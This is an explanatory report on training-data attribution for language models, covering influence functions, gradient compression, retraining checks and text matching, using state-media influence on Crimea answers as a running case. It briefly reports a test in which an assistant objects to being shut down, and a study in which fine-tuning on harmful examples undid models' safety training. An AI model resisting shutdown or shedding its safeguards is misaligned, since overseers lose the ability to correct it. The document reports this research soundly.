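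The gradient of the loss on a document is θ − x. For a favourable document, this is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by one unit for each unit of θ, and a is also 1, because the output is the weight itself. The formula predicts that removing one favourable document changes the output by

(1/10) × 1 × 1 × (−0.6) = −0.06

Retraining gives the true answer. Three of the remaining nine documents are favourable, so the new mean is 3/9, or about 0.333, and the output has fallen by 0.067. The formula comes out slightly low because it divides by ten, although only nine documents hold the output in place after the removal. With a million documents instead of ten, this error would be about one part in a million. (Removing several documents at once brings larger errors.)

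For an unfavourable document the formula predicts a rise of 0.04, and the true rise is 0.044. The ten predictions add up to zero, because four falls of 0.06 offset six rises of 0.04. This always happens at an exact minimum, where the documents' gradients cancel. An influence score therefore measures how strongly a document pulls the answer away from where all the documents together have put it. It is not a share of the credit, and it can't be turned directly into a statement such as "state-controlled media: 5%".

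### What the formula estimates in a real model

The derivation assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss and that there is only one minimum. Neither is true of a language model, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and many different settings of the weights fit the training text about equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that no direction is completely flat.

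Damping also changes what the formula estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that for real networks the formula approximates the "proximal Bregman response function". This function describes how the finished model would change if it were adjusted to fit one document a little better, with a penalty for moving far from its current weights and outputs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, interprets its influence scores the same way.

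In the Crimea example, the formula estimates how today's chatbot would answer if a certain article counted slightly more from now on. The counterfactual test concerns a chatbot that never trained on the article. An early article might have affected how the model came to represent the whole subject, and a calculation that stays close to the finished weights could miss this. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss such large reorganisations, and they tested their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function rather than against retraining.

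### Making it affordable

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which no computer can store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided building it by approximating H⁻¹a, the only part of the calculation that involves the Hessian, in repeated small steps. The result can be reused for every training document, because each document's score is the dot product of H⁻¹a with that document's gradient. But the approximation can take thousands of steps and has to be repeated for each new answer.

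Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, replaced the steps with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer of the network separately and builds the layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC stores one table of a million entries for the inputs, another for the error signals at the outputs, and a million correction factors. Fitting these takes a lot of computation but happens only once per model. Influence functions had previously been used on models with at most 300 million weights, and the new method worked on one with 52 billion. However, the calculation covered only the layers that hold most of the weights. It left out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another.

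The remaining problem was computing a gradient for every training document, which for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first selected 10,000 candidates that shared distinctive words with the question and answer. This takes little computation, but it excludes documents that influenced the answer without resembling it, which are among the most interesting. The second compressed the calculations for many answers so that a single pass through the documents could serve them all. They scanned at least 10 million passages this way. At 512 tokens (words or parts of words) each, that is about 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the pretraining text.

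Other researchers compress the documents' gradients with a technique called random projection. They multiply each gradient by a suitable table of random numbers, which reduces it to a much shorter list. The dot products between these short lists remain close to those between the original gradients. A developer can compute and store the short lists once, then search them for each new answer.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) combines random projection with a method that treats the model's output as if it changed in a straight line with the weights, which reduces the problem to a standard statistical one with a known solution. It also averages over several models trained on random parts of the data to reduce the effect of chance in any one training run. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that TRAK may fail to distinguish influential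 documents from unrelated ones if the lists of numbers produced by random projection are too short.

Longer lists need a bigger table of random numbers. Reducing the gradients of an 8-billion-weight model to about 4,000 numbers would take a 128-terabyte table, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). Their method, LoGra, compresses the signals entering and leaving each layer before they combine into a gradient, so its tables need only about 1 gigabyte. They tested it on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with a billion tokens of web text. By their estimate, EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours on a high-end graphics processor to score this text for 256 answers. LoGra scored it almost 6,500 times faster, taking under two hours, after about two and a half days to compute and store the compressed gradients.

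Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a model's entire pretraining text. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on the English part of C4, the web dataset in which Dobrovolsky counted pages with Crimean addresses, and compressed the gradient of each of its 365 million passages to 65,536 numbers. Their method, TrackStar, also gives less weight to whatever all the questions have in common, such as their standard wording, and scales every gradient to the same length, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tend to rank highest. An index like this could rank the English pages that call Simferopol Russian by their estimated effect on the answer "Russia", but the ranking would apply only to this model.

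### Following the training run

Another group of methods uses what happened during training. Each time the model trains on a document, its weights shift a little against the document's gradient. This shift raises or lowers the loss on the answer by an amount that one can estimate with a dot product. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed adding up these changes over the whole run. Its method, TracIn, doesn't need the Hessian.

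In TracIn's ideal form, the scores for all the documents add up to the total fall in the loss on the answer over training. This makes them more like shares of the credit than influence-function scores are, although some can be negative. Pruthi and colleagues also argue that TracIn works better when a dataset contains copies. It scores each copy by what it contributed when the model trained on it, even if removing that copy alone would change nothing.

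Developers don't store the weights after every training step, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that using only a few checkpoints can make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoint also matters. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one did, because the gradients were small by the end. With open models, the last checkpoint is often the only one available.

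*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced SOURCE, a method that combines the two approaches. It divides the training run into segments, assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay the same within each segment, and applies a formula like the one above to each. Six checkpoints were enough in the paper's experiments. SOURCE doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum, and it can handle training in stages, which is important for chatbots because they are trained on web text first and example dialogues later. A standard influence function would treat both as one collection and assume that the final weights fit all of it as well as possible, although the later training has usually moved the weights away from the best fit to the web text.

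### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) avoids the inverse Hessian in a different way. The method makes many small random changes to the finished weights, favouring changes that leave the model still fitting the training data, and records the loss on the document and on the answer each time. If the two losses rise and fall together, changes that make the model better at predicting the document also make the answer more likely, so the document supports the answer.

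The exact measure is the covariance, a statistic of how much two quantities vary together. For well-behaved models, its main term equals the classical formula. In the ten-document example, the random changes spread the output around 0.4 with a variance of 1/10, so the covariance between the loss on a favourable document and the output is (0.4 − 1) × 1/10 = −0.06, the same prediction as before.

Kreer and colleagues found their method about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models in their speed test, but the test covered only 400 training passages and 18 answers. The method computes the loss on every document for each random change, and the test used 2,000 changes. Applying it to a whole corpus in the same way would mean running all the text through the model 2,000 times, which would take hundreds of times as much computation as training the model. The method is therefore better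 suited to examining a short list of suspect documents than to finding them.

### Who could run this for a commercial chatbot

The table lists what each method requires and the largest scale at which it was applied in the work that introduced it. All seven methods also need the model's final weights and the documents they score.

| Method | Applied by | Further requirements | Largest model and data |
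| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EK-FAC | Grosse and colleagues | One expensive fit per model | 52 billion weights; at least 10 million passages |
| TRAK | Park and colleagues | Several models trained on random parts of the data | 300 million weights; fine-tuning data only |
| LoGra | Choe and colleagues | 3.5 terabytes of stored gradients | 8 billion weights; 1 billion tokens |
| TrackStar | Chang and colleagues | 87 terabytes of stored gradients; records from the training run | 8 billion weights; 160 billion tokens, the full training text |
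| TracIn | Pruthi and colleagues | Checkpoints | An image classifier; over a million pictures |
| SOURCE | *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* | A few checkpoints | Models small enough to retrain hundreds of times |
| Bayesian influence function | Kreer and colleagues | Thousands of random changes to the weights | 2.8 billion weights; a few hundred passages |

Someone who can only type questions into a chatbot can't use any of these methods, because computing the gradients requires the model's weights. For ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, only the developer has both the weights and the training text. An outside auditor would need the developer to share both or run the calculation for them.

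Outsiders can fully check an attribution only if the model's developers publish its training data as well as its weights, as Olmo 3's developers do. Meta released Llama 3's weights but not the 15 trillion tokens it trained on, so Choe and colleagues had to assume that most of their web sample was in the training data. If it wasn't, their scores describe how certain documents would affect the model if it were trained on them, rather than how they shaped it. Software is no longer much of an obstacle. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a library for attribution at the scale of large language models, and an open-source library called Bergson appeared the same year.

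Cost is a smaller barrier for a developer than for anyone else. If LoGra's computing time and storage grew in proportion to the amount of text, compressing the gradients for Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would take roughly 890,000 processor-hours. At the $4 an hour that Choe and colleagues give, that would be about $3.5 million, and the gradients would need more than 50,000 terabytes of storage. A bigger model would cost more. A large AI company could pay this once per model, but few universities could. Each new answer would then require another search through the stored gradients, so the method is more practical for investigating selected answers than for labelling every reply in real time.

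Even a developer with full access to the model and its training data would have trouble tracing how the later stages of training influenced an answer. Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretrained models. They say their results show how a model became able to produce an answer, not why the finished assistant gave that answer rather than another.

### What influenced larger models

Grosse and colleagues compared four research models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Their clearest finding was that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. In one test, a user tells an AI assistant that it is about to be shut down, and the assistant objects. For the smallest model, the most influential passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer; one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest, the most influential passage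 came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew why they have to leave, and another described a man close to death in the desert.

Some high-scoring passages seemed irrelevant and got nearly all their influence from a handful of tokens. The researchers generally left these out of the examples they displayed, so the examples look tidier than the raw results. The researchers don't know whether such passages reflect errors in the method or real influences that make no sense to a human reader.

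Influence across languages was also stronger in larger models. The researchers took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown answer, translated the question and answer into Korean and Turkish, and measured the passages' influence again. Their influence was close to zero in the smallest model and increased with model size. If this holds for political text, English-language state media could affect what a model answers in Turkish, and a disclosure that considered only sources in the user's language would miss that effect.

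A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. By that pattern, the address "Simferopol, Russian Federation" should make a model more likely to name Russia when asked about Simferopol, while "Russia's resorts include Simferopol" should have much less effect. The models studied were from 2023, and newer ones may have overcome this limitation.

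For simple facts, the influential documents are easier to recognise. Even in the smallest model, the top passages for a question about measuring inflation often contained the answer. Chang and colleagues found that as models grew and trained for longer, influential passages became more likely to state the fact. This fits the shutdown example, since in both cases the larger model depends less on coincidences of wording. But for moderately common facts, only about 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. Another 40% didn't state it but matched at least part of one of the names involved. When the model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have been guessing from the name.

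No single document accounted for much of an answer. In Grosse and colleagues' measurements, an influence of 0.1 means that adding one more copy of a passage would make the answer about 10% more likely. Scores above that were rare for the eight answers they plotted from the largest model, and none reached 1. But influence was unevenly spread. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the research, places typical answers between text copied from a few documents and a combination of millions. Even an accurate list of the ten most influential articles would therefore explain little of an answer about Crimea, and an estimate for state media as a whole would have to combine a very large number of small scores.

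## How reliable influence estimates are for whole types of source

Adding up the influence scores of individual documents can give a wrong estimate for state media as a whole, either because the scores themselves are wrong or because the documents' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers have looked for both problems, mostly in small models, because the only direct check is to retrain a model without the documents.

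### Checking estimates by retraining

Removing one document usually changes a model less than randomness in training does, so researchers remove many at once. The standard measure of success is the linear datamodeling score, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) describe in *MAGIC*. Researchers leave out a random selection of training documents, such as 1% of them, retrain the model and record how probable it makes a given answer. They also predict that probability by adding up the removed documents' influence scores. They repeat this for many random selections and calculate the rank correlation between predictions and results. A score of 1 means that the method ranked the removals by effect perfectly, and 0 means that its ranking was no better than random.

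In the ten-document example, four documents are favourable to a government, six are not, and the model outputs their mean, 0.4. The formula predicts that the output will fall by 0.06 for each favourable document removed and rise by 0.04 for each unfavourable one. It therefore predicts 0.28 after removing two favourable documents, 0.38 after removing one of each, and 0.48 after removing two unfavourable ones. The actual outputs are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. Every prediction is slightly off, but the three are in the right order, so the score is 1.

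A high score therefore shows that a method can rank removals by their effect, but not that it can estimate how large each effect is. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of EK-FAC and TRAK were not of the right order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to plot them beside the true results. A disclosure that gave a percentage would need the right magnitude as well as the right ranking.

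Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods for estimating influence in *Bergson*, which introduces the attribution library of the same name. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times with different documents missing, and checked the predictions for 50 test passages. TrackStar scored 0.18, EK-FAC 0.26, SOURCE 0.39 and MAGIC 0.98.

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, saves the state of the model during training and works backwards through the whole run to calculate exactly how the output responds to each document's weight in training. Its score suggests that the idea behind influence functions is sound, and that the other methods lose most of their accuracy through the approximations they use to reduce computation. MAGIC also worked on a larger model, with 7 billion weights, which Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned on biology text. They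 used MAGIC to find the 10% of tokens that had helped the model most with questions about dangerous biology, and retrained it without them. The loss on those questions rose about 20 times as much as when they removed a random 10%.

But for each new answer, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model did. That is feasible for a short round of fine-tuning but not for the pretraining of a commercial chatbot.

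In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) tested less compute-intensive methods on pretraining itself. They trained a model on selections from a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text and tried to predict how well it would do on five sets of science, common-sense and reasoning questions. On average, TRAK scored 0.12, TracIn 0.17 and their own method, also called GRASP, 0.36. GRASP adds up the documents' scores and then adjusts the total for overlap, so that a second document that would move the model in the same direction as the first counts for less.

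This doubles the best earlier result, but a rank correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranks. It is the best direct evidence on pretraining, but it comes from a model far too small to hold a conversation about Crimea. The model had 50 million weights, 1/160 as many as the 8-billion-weight model whose full training text Chang and colleagues searched. Min and colleagues chose this size because the test required retraining the model for every selection.

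### Checking estimates against known sources

Researchers can also check influence estimates using documents whose effect they already know. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, on 20 examples of harmful answers mixed with harmless ones. This made the models comply with about 90% of harmful requests. The researchers then used three low-compute influence methods to find the training example most responsible for each harmful answer.

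When half the examples were harmful, the methods picked a harmful one for Llama at least 92% of the time. When only 8% were harmful, they did so at most 7% of the time, no better than picking at random, and the best figure for Mistral was 21%. State media make up far less than 8% of most training collections. The methods did well at matching arithmetic problems to similar ones (94% or more) but poorly at matching sentences by emotion.

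Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. First, damping, the constant that makes the Hessian invertible, can be so much larger than the Hessian that the part of the calculation that takes the most computation contributes almost nothing. Second, fine-tuning may never reach a minimum. Third, the weights can move without changing the model's behaviour much. Harmless and harmful examples moved Llama's weights equally far, but only the harmful ones undid its safety training. This third reason is the weakest, because an influence function accounts for the direction the weights move as well as the distance.

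The researchers also did not test EK-FAC or other more accurate methods, and they mostly judged success by category. They assumed that a harmful answer came from a harmful example, which is plausible because harmless examples alone had almost no effect. It is less obvious that a sentence about sadness is influenced most by other sad sentences.

Planting invented facts removes this doubt, because nothing else in the model's training data could contain them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, using a test called the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. They then asked about each function in a format that none of its documents used. If *N* documents stated a fact, recall was the share of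 them that appeared among the attribution method's top *N* results.

With one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. Random picks would find 2% of the right documents in both cases because there were 50 facts. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions brought TRAK's recall close to zero. In a second task, about invented rules for sorting objects, no influence method exceeded 0.32.

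Comparing the model's internal representations of the question and the documents also did badly on CATT, although the same technique was right at least 96% of the time in the harmful-answer test. The results probably differ because harmful requests resemble one another, while Yu and colleagues deliberately worded their questions differently from the documents.

### Repairing the scores

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way a document's score combines those of its tokens. The usual loss for a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it, and the gradient of this loss contains the factor 1 − *p*. If the model already gives a probability of 99% to the token that states the fact, the factor is 0.01, so that token adds almost nothing to the document's score and hundreds of irrelevant tokens outweigh it. Repetition probably makes this worse, because training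 on a fact 50 times raises the probability the model gives that token.

Their first change was to replace the loss with the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], whose gradient points the same way but lacks the factor 1 − *p*. Their second was to average the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, such as the top ten. They tested the simplest method with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant documents added. Recall rose from 0.01 to 0.35 with the first change alone, to 0.30 with the second alone, and to 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

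The original low scores were accurate in one sense, however, because removing one of 50 documents that state the same fact barely changes the answer. The repaired method instead identifies which documents state the fact, which is closer to what a disclosure about source types needs.

Some causal evidence also supports the repair. On a separate benchmark of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the new loss, removing TRAK's top documents lowered the model's accuracy by 40% instead of 8%. With both changes, removing EK-FAC's top documents lowered it by 46% instead of 30%. However, restricting the score to the top tokens generally made little difference on this benchmark. The best number of tokens to keep also varied between tasks, and nobody would have the right answers needed to choose it for a real training collection. All the CATT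 questions had one-token answers.

### Why political narratives are the hard case

All the conditions that lowered recall in these tests are more severe for a political narrative. State media repeat and reword the same account across thousands of articles, and other sites copy them. Independent reports of the same events are natural distractors because they share names, places and dates with the state account but may support the opposite conclusion.

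Narratives also affect tone more than they affect single facts. The answer "Crimea is Russian" depends on one word, and a method can look for the training tokens that led the model to choose it. If an answer describes a government as "stable" and its critics as "disruptive", the slant may come from small choices in every sentence, with no decisive token.

To trace such a slant, researchers first have to express it as a number. Quirke and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to generate several answers to the same question, have another model grade each for the behaviour of interest, and find the documents that push the original model towards the higher-graded answers. Researchers have used this method to find and filter out fine-tuning data that made a model misbehave, with results at least as good as a specialised classifier's. For politics, though, the estimate would also depend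 on what the grading model rates as favourable.

Toxicity is roughly comparable to tone, because both are qualities of the writing rather than facts. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and others on a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10% of documents that EK-FAC ranked as most responsible for toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Toxicity fell four- to tenfold only when the researchers penalised particular clusters of tokens during training instead of deleting whole documents. Offensive words are much easier to pinpoint than a favourable tone, so document scores are probably a poor guide to tone as well.

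### Adding up scores by source type

Even when the scores for individual documents are accurate, their sum may not match the effect of removing those documents together. In the ten-document example, removing all four favourable documents leaves only the six zeros, so the output falls from 0.4 to 0. Adding the four scores predicts a fall of only 4 × 0.06 = 0.24, to 0.16. The formula misses 40% of the effect because it divides by the original ten documents, although only six remain.

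In this example, the share of the effect that the formula captures always equals the share of documents that remain, which is 90% when one of ten is removed and 60% when four are. State media supply about 0.2% of English web pages, but their share of the documents that matter to a political answer could be much larger, because most web pages have no bearing on politics. Among Chinese documents that mention certain political keywords, Waight and colleagues found that up to 24% matched state-coordinated text. If only the documents with those keywords mattered to an answer, the formula would capture about 76% of the effect of removing the matching ones.

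A more careful calculation recomputes the Hessian from the remaining documents. The gradients of the four favourable documents sum to −2.4, and dividing by the remaining six gives −0.4, which is exactly the true fall. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found this correction accurate, but it requires a new inverse Hessian for each group. That is feasible for the model they studied, logistic regression, which is a simple statistical model with a single minimum.

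Plain sums of influence estimates worked better than Koh and colleagues had expected. They removed 1,700 groups from each of five datasets, most of them made up of examples with something in common. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the examples. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. On that evidence, a sum could correctly show that one source type mattered more than another while understating the influence of both. Koh and colleagues also showed that this correlation isn't guaranteed in general.

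Adding up individual influence estimates often fails in neural networks. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* reports tests on groups of very similar examples, in which the correlation between plain sums and retraining results ranged from strong to almost zero. Adding a term for how each pair's effects on the answer overlap raised the correlation by up to 0.67. The largest network in these tests was a small image classifier. The correction would also change nothing in the ten-document example, because the error there comes from how far the weight moves, not from how the output responds to it.

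A source type's share of the text is no substitute for an influence estimate either. Koh and colleagues studied a dataset written by paid online workers and found that a worker's estimated influence was unrelated to how many examples they wrote.

### When only the group matters

Users see the model's answer, not its numerical output. Suppose the model gives a favourable answer whenever that output is above 0.3. Removing any one of the four favourable documents leaves the output at 0.333, so the answer stays favourable. Removing any two leaves it at 0.25, and the answer changes. The four documents therefore decide the answer together, although none of them does so alone.

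Suppose two of the four documents come from state media and two from travel sites. With the threshold at 0.3, removing either pair changes the answer, so both source types shaped it. With the threshold at 0.2, the answer stays favourable unless both pairs are removed, so neither type passes the counterfactual test, even though the documents are the same.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this kind of redundancy in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. Let *s* be 1 if state media are in the training data and 0 if they are not, and let *t* be the same for travel sites. If either is enough for a favourable answer, the outcome is *s* + *t* − *st*, which equals 1 unless both are missing. No pair of fixed scores can reproduce this. Removing one source type leaves the outcome at 1, so each score would have to be 0. But removing both lowers the outcome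 to 0, so the two scores would have to add up to 1.

Heidari and colleagues address this by training many models on different combinations of sources and fitting a formula that allows for such interactions. They tested the method on 24 groups of training data, which can be combined in 16.8 million ways. After about a thousand training runs, it predicted the results of untried combinations with 89% less error than fixed scores did. However, the models were small and trained on an artificial arithmetic task, and it isn't feasible to train a large model a thousand times.

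Sums can also hide effects that cancel out. Matlin and colleagues warn that a broad category may contain documents that push in opposite directions. For example, "state-controlled media" covers both Russian and Ukrainian outlets, so a total near zero for an answer about Crimea could mean that neither had any effect or that both had large but opposite effects.

The linear datamodeling score is not designed to detect these failures. Suppose ten documents carry the same claim and a test removes a random 1% of the training data. The chance that all ten are removed is about 1 in 10²⁰, so the test will almost never measure what happens when the claim is gone. Even MAGIC's near-perfect score is for random removals, and removing a whole type of source is far from random.

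### Training with and without a source type

The alternative to these estimates is ablation, which means training two models, one with the source type and one without it. Ablation measures the group's effect directly, including any redundancy within the group. It can also take less computing than MAGIC, which needs several training runs' worth for each answer, because a model trained without state media can be reused for any number of questions.

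*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports how the National Library of Norway and two universities tested the effect of copyrighted text, to help the government decide how to compensate authors. They trained models with 7 billion weights on a collection of 40 billion words and on an extended one of 82 billion that included publishers' books and newspapers. They also gave the model trained on the smaller collection extra training on nine selections, such as newspapers only or fiction only. Books and newspapers tended to improve the models' Norwegian, but fiction seemed to make it worse.

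The Norwegian project trained 17 models and used 270,000 processor-hours. Each of the two main models trained from scratch took about 50,000 processor-hours, which would cost around $200,000 at $4 an hour. Llama 3 trained on nearly 60 times as much text, so training a model of similar size on that much text with one source type left out might cost $12 million. Repeating the run to rule out chance would multiply that cost, and the Norwegian project didn't repeat any of its runs.

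Influence estimates also depend on what replaces the missing text. De la Rosa and colleagues trained both main models for the same number of steps, so they used the smaller collection about three times and the larger one about twice. The comparison was therefore partly between new text and repeated text. Books and newspapers also made up only 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words. Much of the rest was text in other languages, which the researchers added to keep the proportions the same.

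A developer who removed state media would face the same choice. Training on less text might make the model worse overall, and repeating the remaining text would give its content extra weight. Replacing state media with independent journalism would measure the difference between two kinds of news, which is a different counterfactual, as Matlin and colleagues point out. Waight and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they trained Llama 2 on scripted and unscripted Chinese news. Removing state media would leave a tiny gap in English, but they supply 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, so a model trained without them might answer differently simply because it knew less Uyghur.

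The developer would also have to find every copy of the text. Deleting known government and news websites would leave most copies of Chinese state text in place. If the model could learn the same narrative from those copies, the developer could wrongly conclude from the ablation that state media had no effect.

One way to reduce the computation needed is to add a source type at the end of training, as in the nine Norwegian selections, which took between 4,800 and 9,100 processor-hours each. This probably exaggerates the effect, as in Waight and colleagues' experiment. The other way is to run the comparison on small models, which developers could do many times. But Grosse and colleagues found that influence becomes more abstract and crosses languages more easily as models grow, so a comparison on small models might miss effects that matter in large ones.

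## Matching answers to training text and publishing what a model was trained on

Text matching can run while the user waits because it needs only the answer and the training text, whereas influence functions need the model's weights and a gradient for every document. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) presented the first tool to match answers to the full training data of a modern language model in real time. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open Olmo models. For the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 2, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the text from later training.

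### How the search works

Scanning 4.6 trillion tokens for every phrase in an answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so passages that begin with the same words are next to each other, as in a dictionary. To find the longest match for "rejoined Russia after a referendum under armed guard", the program looks up where those words would go in the order. If the full phrase doesn't occur, one of the two neighbouring passages shares the most opening words with it. The program therefore needs only one lookup for each starting point in the answer, and it can run all the lookups at once.

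The program discards any match that lies inside a longer one. A match also can't continue past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.

The second step keeps only the most distinctive matches. For each match, the program multiplies the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. It keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. The number of matches it keeps is 5% of the answer's token count, or 23 matches for an answer of 458 tokens.

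Next, the program retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches into a single highlight and combines snippets from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that favours documents sharing uncommon words with a query, in this case the user's question together with the answer. Brighter colours mark the more relevant documents, and for most web text the user can open the document and see its original address.

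In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average for answers averaging 458 tokens. The server had no graphics processors and 40 terabytes of disk space. At the same ratio of disk to text, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would need about 130 terabytes, compared with more than 50,000 terabytes for LoGra's stored gradients. Cost therefore shouldn't stop a commercial developer from offering such a tool.

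### What a match is evidence of

Liu and colleagues had a human expert rate the relevance of the displayed documents from 0 to 3. The top document for each answer averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o's ratings broadly agreed with the expert's but were slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28. The researchers then used GPT-4o to tune the system, which raised GPT-4o's ratings to 1.82 and 1.50. These ratings measure only whether a document is on topic, so an article about Crimea's status could score 3 even if it had no effect on the model.

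The researchers warn that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer, or as evidence for it. Elsewhere they justify the method by the rule of thumb that text sharing an answer's wording is likely to have influenced it. How well this rule holds depends on the match. If a long, unusual sentence occurs in only one training document, the model probably learned it from that document, but removing any one of ten thousand documents that contain the same phrase would probably change nothing.

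A match also can't establish that a document supports the answer, because a fact-check that quotes a Kremlin claim to refute it contains the same words as the original.

Matches may also fall in the wrong part of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements that Olmo 2 gave in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data word for word, and most matches were in the reasoning around the judgement rather than the judgement itself. If the same is true of political answers, OLMoTrace will tend to highlight dates and background and find no match for the sentence that takes a side.

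### The Crimea question in OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace works best on stock sentences. Suppose Olmo's answer includes "Crimea rejoined Russia following a referendum in March 2014", and a Russian state news agency has used that sentence in hundreds of reports. The tool would probably highlight the sentence and show some of the reports with their web addresses. A reader who knew the agency would recognise what kind of source it was.

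The second step would probably drop the words "rejoined Russia" if they matched on their own. If "rejoined" made up one token in a million and "Russia" one in ten thousand, the product of their frequencies would be 10⁻¹⁰. Eight very common tokens, each making up one in a hundred, would have a product of 10⁻¹⁶ and rank ahead. The filter therefore tends to favour longer matches, even though a loaded word or two can slant an answer.

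The search cannot find a paraphrase. If state media wrote that Crimea "returned to its native harbour" and the answer says it "came home", the framing is the same but there is no matching text. A similar problem can be measured in computer code, where variables can be renamed without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables against a method that compares sets of short "fingerprints". OLMoTrace did better on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower. Each new name broke a long match into fragments that many other files also contained. Synonyms would probably have the same effect on a news report.

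The opposite problem arises with common phrases, such as "the 2014 referendum in Crimea". Suppose state media account for 5% of the documents containing a phrase. A reader shown ten of those documents at random would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one from state media. Whether one appeared would depend largely on luck.

Counting every occurrence by publisher would be better than showing ten, and the index can already count phrases quickly. A notice that 1,900 of the 2,000 documents containing a sentence came from Russian state sites would be informative, and anyone with access to the data could check it. But the notice would show where the wording appears, not what caused the answer, and its count for state sites would leave out copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the matching Chinese text.

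Merging overlapping matches can also mislead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that merging can create a highlighted passage that never occurs as a whole in the training data. If one document contains "Crimea rejoined Russia after a referendum" and another contains "after a referendum that most countries reject", an answer that joins the two gets one continuous highlight. The reader might wrongly conclude that some publisher wrote the whole sentence.

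### Describing the training data as a whole

A developer can publish a description of everything the model trained on instead of tracing each answer. The description is the same for every answer, so it is much easier to produce but a weaker disclosure.

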